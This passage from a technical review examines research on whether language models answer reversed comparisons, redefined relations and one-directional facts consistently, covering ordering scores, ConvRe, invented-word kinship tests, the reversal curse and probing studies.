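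The thresholds matter more, and any one rate depends to a fair extent on where they are set. Arcuschin and colleagues recomputed the rates under 20 combinations of thresholds. When they required an accuracy gap of 40 points and a lean of 3%, GPT-4o-mini's rate was 18.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 10.0%. When they required a gap of 60 points and a lean of 10%, the rates fell to 9.1% and 2.3%.

They also state that the models rank in the same order under all 20 combinations, but their figures don't quite support this. With the gap at 40 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 has a higher rate than GPT-4o if the required lean is 3% (1.1% against 0.6%) and a lower one if it is 7% (0.2% against 0.4%). Only models close together in the ranking switch places like this, and GPT-4o-mini is worst in every combination they print.

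With 100 answers per question, 76% of flagged pairs kept their flag on average, but the share varied widely by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the small budget kept both of its flagged pairs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 kept only 12 of its 22. Because the check retested only flagged pairs, it could lower a model's rate but not raise it. Some unflagged pairs presumably missed the threshold by luck too.

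### Contradiction or ambiguity?

About 2% of the pairs in the finished test, or roughly 97, are still ambiguous. Nine of the 16 entries in the table have fewer flagged pairs than that, so their rates alone can't establish that the models contradict themselves. The interval around the 2% estimate runs up to 4.3%, and only GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 32B have rates above that.

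The estimate of how many questions are ambiguous is somewhat uncertain. A second annotator put the share at 1.5%, close to the first annotator's figure, but the two often picked different questions. Of the 400 questions, ten were marked ambiguous by at least one annotator and only three by both.

Still, ambiguity probably accounts for far fewer flags than this comparison allows. An ambiguous question leads to a flag only if the model changes its reading when the names are swapped, and changes it in the direction it generally leans. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the same 97 or so ambiguous pairs as every other model but has only seven flagged pairs in all, so nearly all the ambiguous pairs went unflagged, though ambiguity may explain some or all of those seven.

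Two of the published examples from low-rate models look questionable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the large budget said eight times out of ten that the city of Mérida has a smaller area than Pavlohrad, and nine times out of ten that Pavlohrad is smaller. But Spanish Wikipedia gives Mérida's area as 27 square kilometres and English Wikipedia gives 59, as Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge. DeepSeek R1 mostly denied that Carson City, Nevada, is north of Cape May County, New Jersey, and always denied the reverse. The county's northern tip is further north than Carson City, but its middle is further south.

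Film release dates leave less room for this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking said all 25 times that the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and 23 times out of 25 that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*. The researchers based this example on one of the two pairs flagged at the small budget. Even the model with the lowest rate therefore produces some real contradictions, here about a film whose date it didn't know.

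### Do many comparisons fit one ordering?

A model's answers can be consistent within every swapped pair and still contradict each other across pairs. Suppose its answers put A before B, B before C, and C before A. When the questions are reversed, its answers put B after A, C after B, and A after C. A paired test would find no contradiction because each answer matches its reversed form, but no ordering of the three events fits all six answers.

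Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, measure this by looking for the ordering that fits a model's answers best and counting the answers that go against it. For the three events, the possibilities are:

| Ordering | Answers that go against it |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 |
| B, C, A | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, A, C | 4 |
| C, B, A | 4 |

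The best any ordering can do is to go against two answers, namely the two forms of one comparison. With N things there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and the inconsistency score is

score = answers against the best ordering / (N(N − 1)/2)

Here the score is 2/3, or 67%. The maximum is 100%, which a model would reach by answering "before" to every question. For each pair, it would then have said both that A comes before B and that B comes before A, and any ordering must contradict one of those answers. The score therefore mixes two kinds of failure, cycles and contradictions between swapped questions, and a model can score very high just by favoring one answer.

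With 20 things there are 190 pairs and 380 answers, so a score of 4.21% means eight of the 380 answers would have to change. Finding the true minimum is an NP-complete problem, which means no known method solves every case quickly, and it soon becomes impractical as the number of things grows. Lin and colleagues approximate the minimum by ranking each thing by how many answers put something else before it. Their scores can therefore be somewhat too high, but never too low.

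They drew most of their questions from World Model, the same collection that Arcuschin and colleagues used. But where Arcuschin and colleagues had picked obscure entries, many of these are famous, including Steve Jobs, New York and all the American states. A selection of the scores, in per cent and rounded to one decimal place:

| Model | Artworks | Ancient figures | Recent figures | US cities (east–west / north–south) | US states (east–west / north–south) |
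|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 / 1.1 | 0.4 / 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.9 / 1.9 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.5 / 1.1 | 0.7 / 1.8 |
| o1-mini | 21.9 | 36.8 | 14.5 | 4.7 / 3.7 | 2.3 / 2.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 82.2 / 25.5 | 88.2 / 24.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.2 | 56.1 | 50.1 | 83.9 / 17.9 | 73.8 / 20.7 |

The better models are nearly consistent when comparing American cities or modern celebrities, but much less consistent when comparing the birth dates of people like Wace, a medieval Norman writer. The difference seems to come from what the models have learned. A model that hasn't learned a date has to guess it again in each comparison, and these separate guesses don't produce a consistent order.

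The small models do far worse on east–west than on north–south comparisons. Lin and colleagues attribute this to negative numbers, since American longitudes are negative and −82° lies east of −91°. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that got every such comparison backwards would produce a mirror-image map and a perfect consistency score. To score 80%, a model has to make the mistake in only some comparisons or be biased toward one of the two answers.

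### One map in three forms, and a family tree

For invented places and people, Lin and colleagues supply the facts in the prompt. The ordering is then fixed by those facts instead of being fitted to the model's answers, so the score is an error rate. A model that reversed every comparison would score 0% without the facts, because its answers would still fit a single ordering, and 100% with them.

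The invented map has 20 objects, and the prompt describes it in one of three ways. The first gives each object's coordinates. The second gives each object's distance and direction from one central object. The third is a chain, with the second object placed relative to the first, the third relative to the second, and so on. All three descriptions fix the same east–west and north–south order. The scores, again in per cent, were:

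| Model | Coordinates | Relative to a centre | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 3.15 |
| o1-mini | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.00 | 6.32 / 6.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 26.70 / 26.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 / 0.00 | 4.74 / 3.68 | 72.73 / 72.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.05 / 58.95 | 31.05 / 43.68 | 81.28 / 73.94 |

GPT-4o goes from no errors to a score above 70 on the same map. However, the three forms differ in difficulty as well as wording. With coordinates, the model only has to compare two numbers. With the chain, it may have to add up as many as 19 steps: if the second object is 3 units east of the first and the third is 5 units west of the second, the third is 2 units west of the first. The three reasoning models (the top three rows) handle this much better, which suggests that GPT-4o struggled with the arithmetic and not with "east of".

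The levels in this table should be read with caution. By the formula that Lin and colleagues give, guessing between east and west should score about 50%, yet several models score well above 70%. Reversing the map could produce scores this high, but the answers would then fit a single ordering, and GPT-4o's did not. The published figures are more likely errors per pair, with two answers to each pair, in which case guessing would score about 100%. The comparison between columns holds under either reading.

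DeepSeek-V3's results in the first column are strange, since the model was given the coordinates. Under a second scoring method, which also fits an ordering to the answers, it scores only 10.08 and 11.76 in that column. Taken at face value, these results mean that most of its answers agreed with one another but described the wrong map.

Kinship can't be scored with an ordering, because "parent of" isn't an ordering. The prompt gives ten relations among 11 people, and the model has to work out the rest, with about 30 possible answers from "husband" to "great-granddaughter". Error rates ranged from 1.96% for o4-mini to 84.31% for a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with DeepSeek-R1 at 9.80% and GPT-4o at 13.73%. Most errors involved in-laws or a person's sex. In one example, E is the husband of F, F has a daughter, A, and A has a daughter, X. E also has a son, C, who is the father of Z.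 E is therefore the grandfather of both X and Z, but DeepSeek-R1 answered that he was the great-grandfather of Z and the grandmother of X.

Lin and colleagues also gave the models chains that contradicted themselves and told them to report any inconsistency. The success rate was 98.95% for o4-mini, 58.42% for DeepSeek-R1 and 15.00% for GPT-4o. These figures should be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a model that called every chain inconsistent would have scored 100%.

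### Repairing an ordering

If most of a model's comparisons are right, they can be used to correct the rest. Lin and colleagues try this in two ways. One, a graph method, treats each answer as an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. It finds clusters of items whose arrows form cycles, picks an order within each cluster, and reverses the arrows that contradict that order.

The energy method starts from the other end. It gives each thing a position x on a line, and charges each answer "i comes before j" a penalty:

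E = max(0, 1 + x_i − x_j)

The penalty is zero if i sits at least one unit before j. A standard optimization procedure, gradient descent, then shifts the positions to bring the total down. If the answers contain no cycle, the total can reach zero. For the cycle of A, B and C it can't, because the positions cancel out:

(1 + x_A − x_B) + (1 + x_B − x_C) + (1 + x_C − x_A) = 3

The total penalty is therefore at least 3 wherever the three events are placed. The orderings A, B, C and B, C, A, with one unit between neighbours, both have a penalty of exactly 3, so only comparisons with other things can favour one over the other.

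The scores from the two methods have a correlation of 0.982, which suggests that the approximations are reasonable. But both methods start from the same answers, so comparing them couldn't reveal a problem with the answers themselves.

Repair works well when errors are few and scattered. Lin and colleagues took the true positions of the American states, reversed some of the comparisons at random and recovered almost the right order as long as they hadn't reversed many. After repair, GPT-4o's answers look like a map of the United States with some states a little out of place, while Qwen2-7B's look close to random. For the better models, supplying a few true facts during the repair corrects the remaining errors. GPT-4o needed 14 of the 1,275 east–west comparisons and 22 of the north–south ones.

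Teaching small models the underlying facts did less to make them consistent. After further training on dates and coordinates, Llama-3-8B gave the right date for 80% of the artworks, up from 15%, but its inconsistency on them fell by only 1.2 points. Qwen2-7B also learned some of the facts but became more inconsistent on every dataset.

Both repair methods assume that the answers reflect a single ordering and that departures from it are mistakes. This is safe for dates and places, which have only one correct ordering, but it may not be for preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether randomness around one ranking could explain the cycles in models' choices, and finds that it couldn't for any model or dataset in the study. In one case, a model asked whom to sacrifice chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an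 old woman, and, strongly, the old woman over the athlete.

The wording of the question also greatly affects how often models contradict themselves. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) applies the same kind of cycle count to choices between numbers. When models were asked which number they "would put first", 0.2% of their choices went against the ordering that best fit them. When they were asked which they would "personally fancy", a third did. The first question can be read as a request for numerical order, which would explain why those answers were so consistent.

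### More recent models

Nobody appears to have published results from Arcuschin and colleagues' test or Lin and colleagues' test on a model released in 2026, at least in preprints up to the start of October. The rates above may therefore be too high for current models.

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) collects probabilities from Qwen, Gemma and Llama models for complementary descriptions of one fact, such as "A before B" and "B before A". The two probabilities should sum to 1, but they often didn't, even when the prompt contained the evidence. For Qwen, most of the failures came from three kinds of fact, one of which was the order of events.

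*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) contains the test most similar to the ordering test. Each prompt describes an imaginary line of 4 to 1,024 people through statements about neighbours ("Amy is in front of Bob"), given in shuffled order, and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version of each prompt describes the same line but rewords some of the statements from the other person's side ("Bob is behind Amy"). The question and its right answer stay the same, so this is a test of invariance.

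GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, gave these results at four levels of reasoning effort, in per cent:

| Effort | Up to 1,024 people: accuracy, original / reworded | Up to 1,024 people: same answer to both | 2,048 people: accuracy, original / reworded | 2,048 people: same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 / 82.6 | 79.2 | 67.0 / 67.5 | 60.5 |
| Low | 97.7 / 96.9 | 96.0 | 64.5 / 53.0 | 82.5 |
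| Medium | 99.4 / 98.8 | 98.4 | 85.0 / 61.5 | 68.5 |
| High | 99.9 / 99.4 | 99.4 | 94.0 / 65.0 | 67.0 |

Reasoning removes almost all of the inconsistency with up to 1,024 people in the line. The inconsistency returns at 2,048, but Jiang and Zhai warn that those prompts also present the line differently, so length may not be the only cause. Agreement means little without accuracy, as the low-effort row shows. The model mostly gave one default answer to everything, so it answered both versions the same way 82.5% of the time, more than at any other level, but was right only slightly more often than chance.

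Without reasoning, models start to fail on much shorter lines. Qwen3.5-27B, another 2026 model, gave matching answers for 95.0% of the pairs with four people and 79.0% of those with eight. Accuracy also depends on how the relation is worded. With the same lines of people, GPT-4.1, from 2025, answered 93.1% of the "in front of" questions correctly and 70.9% of the left–right questions. It answered Yes to 78% of the left–right questions, although Yes was correct for half of them.

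These errors can't come from missing knowledge, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. They may not come from failures of long reasoning either, because a model could answer without working out the whole line. The person at the front appears in only one statement, which puts them ahead of somebody, and finding that statement is enough to answer.

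## Can models use a relation turned round, renamed or learned in one direction?

Phrases like "in front of" and "larger than" appear very often in training data, nearly always with their usual meanings. A tester can remove some of that familiarity by writing a prompt that makes a phrase mean its converse, or one that replaces the phrase with an invented word and defines it. In both cases the prompt contains everything the model needs. A question about a fact from training depends on what the model learned earlier. The model may instead struggle because every sentence it learned the fact from mentioned the two things in the same order, while the question gives the second and asks for the first.

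### A familiar phrase with its meaning reversed

*An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces ConvRe, a test built from 17 relations and 1,240 triples, which are facts in the form (x, relation, y). For example, (sword, has part, hilt) normally means that a sword has a hilt as a part. Some prompts keep this meaning, while others reverse it by stating that (x, has part, y) means that y has x as a part.

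Qi and colleagues took the triples from public databases of such facts. They left out symmetric relations, such as "neighbouring country". They also left out relations like "native language", because a model could guess the direction from the fact that one item is a person and the other is a language.

ConvRe has two matching tasks. In one, the model sees an incomplete triple and picks the sentence that translates it. In the other, it sees a sentence and picks the triple. Here is an item from the triple-to-sentence task:

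- Definition: (x, has part, y) means that y has a part called x.
- Incomplete triple: (?, has part, hilt)
- Option A: an entity that has a part called hilt
- Option B: an entity that is a part of hilt

The hilt is in y's place and the unknown thing is in x's. By the definition, y has x as a part, so the unknown thing is a part of the hilt, and B is right. Knowing that swords have hilts doesn't help here and may even hurt, because "sword" would fit option A.

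The wording can mislead a model too. Option A repeats "has a part called" from the definition, though option B also contains the word "part". In a harder version of the item, option B becomes "an entity that hilt contains", and a model that picks the option worded most like the definition will choose A. Even with ordinary definitions, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 49.0% when the right sentence used "possesses a specific component" and the wrong one used "part".

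With the original wording, and no worked examples or hints, the scores were as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Triple to sentence: ordinary / reversed | Sentence to triple: ordinary / reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small | 51.8 / 51.9 | 50.1 / 49.5 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 79.4 / 36.6 | 97.8 / 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 83.5 / 59.0 | 60.7 / 39.0 |
| GPT-4 | 98.7 / 22.7 | 93.6 / 17.1 |
| claude-instant-1 | 65.7 / 36.8 | 87.2 / 26.2 |
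| claude-1 | 89.7 / 51.4 | 82.3 / 56.6 |

GPT-4 scored between 14% and 23% on reversed definitions, depending on the task and wording, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It mostly answered as if "has part" still had its ordinary meaning. A model that ignored the redefinition would get the reversed items wrong wherever it got the ordinary ones right, so its two scores would add up to about 100%. The scores of Flan-T5-XXL, the largest version of an open Google model, come very close to that total on the sentence-to-triple task.

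Larger models often did worse. On reversed definitions in the sentence-to-triple task, the five sizes of Flan-T5, from smallest to largest, scored 49.5%, 50.2%, 21.2%, 17.8% and 4.8%. But the two smallest also scored about 50% with ordinary definitions, so they were probably guessing. The larger ones had learned the triple's usual meaning and kept applying it when given the reversed definition. Anthropic's models are an exception, since claude-1 did better on reversed definitions than the smaller claude-instant-1.

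Qi and colleagues also replaced the name of each relation with "relation R" in a subset of 328 triples. GPT-4's scores on reversed definitions rose to between 43.9% and 56.1%. The familiar names had evidently biased it towards the wrong answer, but without them it still did no better than random guessing.

Step-by-step reasoning helped much more, at least on one task. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 three worked examples with the reasoning written out, plus a warning to watch the order. Its accuracy on the harder triple-to-sentence items rose from about 16% to 93.0%. Three examples without the reasoning or the warning raised it to only 22.9%. On the sentence-to-triple task, accuracy reached 52.7% with all of these aids.

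All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. In Jiang and Zhai's test, GPT-5.4 handled converses well when it could reason, but the test used "in front of" and "behind" in their ordinary senses. A model could pass it and still fail to follow a definition that contradicts a word's usual meaning.

### An invented word in place of a familiar one

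An invented word has no ordinary meaning that could mislead a model, but it also has no associations that could help. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, measured how much this matters, using 500 small fictional families. Each family appears in two prompts, one in plain English and one with invented words for the relations. In one example, the English prompt gives each person's sex and the facts that Ben is a parent of Eric and Julia is a sibling of Ben, then asks how Julia is related to Eric. The other prompt defines "nuk" as the parent relation, "wug" as the sibling relation and "tor" (unused here) as marriage, then gives the facts as nuk(Ben, Eric) and wug(Julia, Ben). Both prompts ask the question in English, and the correct answer to both is "aunt".

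This is a test of invariance. The model doesn't have to work out what "nuk" means from examples, because the prompt tells it. Pashby ran the test on two Qwen models and two of Google's Gemma models, and had them reply with a single relation word:

| Model | Plain English | Invented words | Gap | Right only in English / only in invented words | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 35.6 | 203 / 25 | 24.0% |
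| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 26.6 | 135 / 2 | 69.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 12.0 | 64 / 4 | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 5.4 | 32 / 5 | 92.0% |

The joint accuracies follow from Pashby's counts. McNemar's test shows that luck is unlikely to explain any of the four gaps. Even for Qwen3.8-Max, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 5 would occur by luck less than once in 100,000 tries.

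In one family, Adam is married to Kevin, and Iris is Kevin's parent, so Adam is Iris's son-in-law. All four models got this right in plain English and wrong with invented words. Three answered "husband", which is Adam's relation to Kevin. They may have understood the invented word for marriage but lost track of whom the question was about. The fourth, Gemma 4 26B, answered "brother-in-law".

Qwen3.8-27B's gap is hard to interpret because the model often gave answers outside the 15 relation words that Pashby accepts. It gave an accepted word for 394 of 500 families in plain English and for only 253 with invented words. Its other answers included "sister", "father" and the gender-neutral "grandchild", and Pashby counted them all as wrong. Some of these may be failures of vocabulary rather than reasoning. Among accepted answers alone, accuracy was 82.0% in plain English and 57.3% with invented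 words, a gap of 24.7 points. But those two percentages come from different sets of families, so 24.7 isn't a corrected version of the 35.6-point gap across all families. The other three models gave accepted words for at least 491 of the 500 families in each form, so invalid answers can't explain much of their gaps.

For Qwen3.8-Max, most of the gap comes from the 66 families involving great-aunts and great-uncles. On the other 434, it got 428 right in plain English and 422 with invented words, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other three models still had gaps of 41.7, 22.8 and 9.0 points on those 434 families.

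### What closes the gap

The gaps were smaller in an earlier run, where many replies were longer than a single word. In that run, Pashby only switched off the models' reasoning mode, and about 40% of the answers from Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B still ran over several lines, often with visible working. The gaps were 32.4 and 15.4 points. The figures of 35.6 and 26.6 come from a rerun that capped each reply at 16 tokens. The rerun also used different instructions, so the cap may not account for the whole difference.

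Allowing the models to reason for up to 512 tokens nearly eliminated the gap:

| Model | Plain English | Invented words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83.6% | 84.8% | −1.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 99.8% | 98.6% | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.6% | 99.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.8% | 95.4% | 1.4 |

For the first three models, this happened because they got much better with invented words, not because they got worse in English. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy with invented words rose by 45 points from the earlier run. With a budget of only 32 tokens, however, all four models did worse on invented words than with reasoning mode off. Pashby suggests the models may have had to stop before they finished working out the answer.

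The answer format also made a surprising difference. In a follow-up, Pashby added irrelevant relatives to the families and tried three formats. The model could name the relation freely, choose from a printed list of the 15 English words, or reply with a letter from a key matching letters to the words.

| Model | Answer format | Plain English | Invented words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Free | 92.0% | 56.4% | 35.6 |
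| Gemma 4 31B | List | 95.6% | 91.6% | 4.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Letter | 99.4% | 99.0% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Free | 61.2% | 49.6% | 11.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | List | 78.8% | 88.6% | −9.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Letter | 87.2% | 89.0% | −1.8 |

Gemma 4 31B's gap in the first row equals Qwen3.8-27B's gap in the main test by coincidence. The list contains no information about "nuk" or "wug", yet it raised Gemma's accuracy with invented words by 35 points, so Gemma's errors without the list can't all have come from being unable to use the definitions. Perhaps the list showed it what kind of answer to look for, or steered it away from answers like "husband" that only repeat a stated fact. With Qwen3.8-27B, the list reversed the gap, and nobody has a good explanation why.

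Pashby's two prompts share the same family, names, question and answer, but differ in more than vocabulary. The invented-word prompt is longer, has facts in brackets instead of sentences, requires the model to look up definitions, and may list the facts in a different order. Lin and colleagues' three descriptions of an invented map had a similar problem. A third prompt with the facts in the form parent(Ben, Eric) would help to separate the effect of the notation from that of the words. Pashby also ran most conditions only once, at a temperature of 1.0, so the intervals around the gaps reflect the choice of families but not variation between runs.

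A model might translate "nuk" into "parent of" and then reason as usual, so the translation could be the only weak step. Pashby accepts this possibility but argues that translating is part of the problem as posed, so a model that does it unreliably still lacks a competence that doesn't depend on wording. That seems right if the question is what the model can do, but it doesn't settle whether the reasoning after the translation is sound. Pashby told the models not to translate, but they did anyway.

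### Facts learned in one order

A fact from training raises a different problem, because the model has to recall it before it can turn it round. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied this with facts that no model could have seen before, about celebrities made up by GPT-4. One was Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts, which means they trained it further on a small set of new texts. The name always came before the description for 30 of the celebrities, and always after it for another 30. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order as the original.

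After training, Berglund and colleagues asked about each fact in both directions. The results for the largest GPT-3 model were:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. Given a description from the name-first group, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set, so it showed no trace of the reversed fact.

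Berglund and colleagues varied the training settings, tried other model sizes and Llama models, enlarged the dataset, and added other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. None of these changes helped the model reverse facts it had seen in only one order. They found the same pattern with instructions. Llama models trained on instructions to answer a given question with a given answer got over 80% of held-out questions right when the instructions put the question first, but under 7% when they put the answer first.

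They also looked for the effect in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time (for example, Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer), which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked for the child of each parent, it succeeded for 33% of the pairs. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 33% covers only pairs where GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its success in that direction was 100% by construction. GPT-4 may also have held back some answers because OpenAI had trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. But Llama models without that training showed the same asymmetry, so the training is less likely to explain the whole effect.

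If a prompt contains the sentence about Daphne Barrington, models can easily answer in either direction because they can use the name and the description together. The failure is therefore not one of logic in the usual sense. A language model learns by predicting each word from the words before it. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of ..." makes the description more likely after the name, but does not directly make the name more likely after the description, which is what a question that starts from the description requires.

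A failed reversal is also not a contradiction. If a model names Tom Cruise's mother but answers "I don't know" when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, both answers can be honest. It would contradict itself only if it named someone else and ruled out Tom Cruise. The reversal curse probably also explains little of the inconsistency on comparisons such as Buffalo with Lota. Those questions contain both names, so the model can recall each city's area from its name, which is the order training texts usually follow.

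A valid reversal test uses the converse relation. *The Reversal Curse* uses "A is B" and "B is A" as shorthand, but *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the second isn't always a valid inverse of the first. For example, "A sparrow is a bird" doesn't imply that a bird is a sparrow. A model that learned to swap the two ends of every sentence would therefore make new mistakes.

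### Word order or meaning?

A model that fails to reverse "A is the father of B" might not know that "son" goes with "father", or it might know this but be unable to recall the fact from B's end. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated these explanations by training small models from scratch on invented families. Suppose the training text contains only "A is the father of B". Two questions then pull apart:

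| Question | Answer | Needs the converse word | Runs against the training order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of A? | B | Yes | No |
| Who is the father of B? | A | No | Yes |

(The invented families have no daughters in this relation.) The models could handle the change of word but not the change of order. Accuracy on questions of the first kind passed 95% under the best training conditions, but on questions of the second kind it peaked at around 50%, even though those questions use the same word as the training text.

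Two other comparisons support this. Symmetric relations such as "friend" showed the same drop when the question ran against the training order, even though they have no converse word to learn. The drop disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders. Zhu and colleagues also trained a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right, and found almost no difference between the two directions.

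The models had to learn the meaning of "father" and "son" from training. Zhu and colleagues tested this with sentences about new people in the prompt, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of ...". With 10,000 families in the training text, models completed 13.5% of these correctly when the text used one phrasing for each family's facts and 95.0% when it used ten. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, completed 6% correctly before further training on 50,000 families and 98.9% afterward. Presumably the training text for the models in Pashby's test included many varied sentences about aunts and none about "wug".

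The evidence on word order comes from small models and text built from templates. Zhu and colleagues didn't check for reversal failures in GPT-2 or any other pretrained model, whose training data may include a fact in many documents and in both orders.

### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is to train on both orders, which *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) does by also training the model on reversed text. Other methods hide some of the words in a sentence and have the model fill them in. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares two of these. One is masked training, the method behind BERT, in which the model sees the words on both sides of each gap. The other adapts the idea to models that write from left to right, which are shown a sentence with gaps and then write it out in full.

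Their training data gave many facts in both directions, to teach the models that the relations were reversible, and held back the reverse of the rest for testing. Ordinary left-to-right training scored close to 0% on those. The two methods did better:

| Dataset | Masked training | Left-to-right with gaps | Either method, never hiding the first entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
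| Comparisons of invented things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The comparisons are sentences like "femp are more dangerous than glon". A score of 16.7% on them shows some success but is far from solving the problem. The first two columns don't give a fair comparison of the methods, because on the last two datasets one method used BERT and the other used a Gemma model more than ten times as large.

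For the last column, Coda-Forno and colleagues changed the training so that it could hide any word except those of the first entity, which meant the models never had to predict "femp" from the rest of the sentence. The models then no longer succeeded on reversed questions. Filling in "... are more dangerous than glon" is nearly the same task as answering the reversed question, so the methods seem to work because the models practise the reverse direction, not because they infer it from the forward one.

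Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, improved a model's answers to reversed questions without training it on the reversed facts. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, yet a pretrained model with a billion parameters then answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before.

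They explain the effect with a one-layer model small enough to analyse exactly. Write s for the vector that represents the person in the question and r for the vector that represents the relation. The scores of the possible answers are then

scores = ½ W(s + r)

where W is a matrix of learned weights. Ma and colleagues assume that the vector for "wife" is minus the vector for "husband", and that the vector for "name" is zero. From "Alice's husband is Bob", the model learns weights that turn Alice + husband into Bob. To answer "Who is Bob's wife?" it has to turn Bob − husband into Alice. Ma and colleagues prove that training on the forward facts alone leaves every possible wife with the same score, so the model can only guess.

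When the identity sentences are added, the model learns from "The name of Alice is Alice" to turn Alice into Alice. But Alice is also (Alice + husband) − husband, the wife of Alice's husband. The model has therefore learned that Alice's husband is named Bob and that his wife is Alice. It has also learned that Bob's name is Bob. Because "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share a name, training transfers the wife from "Alice's husband" to "Bob", and Alice's score for the reversed question rises above the rest.

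The proof depends heavily on its assumption about the vectors. A model that encodes "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband" already represents the converse relation and lacks only the link between the people. Larger models may not encode the two relations as exact opposites, which could be one reason the success rate stopped at 50%. The result is compatible with what Coda-Forno and colleagues found, since the identity sentences do make the model produce "Alice" as an answer, though never in answer to "Bob".

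### Is the relation the same inside the model?

For facts learned in training, the failure seems to lie mostly in recall. When the prompt supplies the definition, accuracy alone can't show whether models misread it or make a mistake afterwards. Researchers can look inside a model with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probing studies below didn't use redefined or invented words, but they tested whether a model represents a relation the same way when its form changes.

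In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) used "relation" broadly to include the link between a sentence and its tense or truth. They tested whether a probe could predict a model's answer to a question about a sentence from the model's representation of the sentence alone. For tense, this worked very well in Llama 3.1 8B and less well in Gemma 2 2B. When they reworded some of the questions, for instance by asking for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No", the effect on the probes varied.

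That is weak evidence that wording changes the representation. Valer and colleagues measured how well a probe works under each wording, but two probes could work equally well while relying on different features. A successful probe also doesn't mean that the model's answers are correct. Llama 3.1 was poor at recognizing subjective statements, yet a probe could recover its wrong answers fairly well.

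A relation and its converse can give quite different results when probed. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained probes to distinguish five kinds of word pair: pairs whose second word is more general (dog, animal), pairs whose second word is more specific (dog, beagle), synonyms, antonyms and random pairs. Averaged over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes recognized 80% of the pairs with a more specific second word and 66% of those with a more general one. When Diera and Scherp suppressed the features that a probe relied on most, the signal for "more specific" collapsed easily, while the signal for "more general" mostly survived.

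This asymmetry would be odd if the model stored "more general than" and "more specific than" as one relation read in two directions. But the words themselves may account for some of the difference, because Diera and Scherp tested no pair in both directions. They also measured the effect of suppression on the probe, not on what the model writes.

Coda-Forno and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether a model stores one fact and uses it in both directions. In models that had learned to answer both the forward and the reverse question, they recorded the internal state just before the model filled in the missing entity, and measured how far apart the states for the two questions were. If the model stored a single fact, these states should be closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts. They were not clearly closer, and in the model with masked training, a fact and its reverse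 were about as far apart as two unrelated facts.

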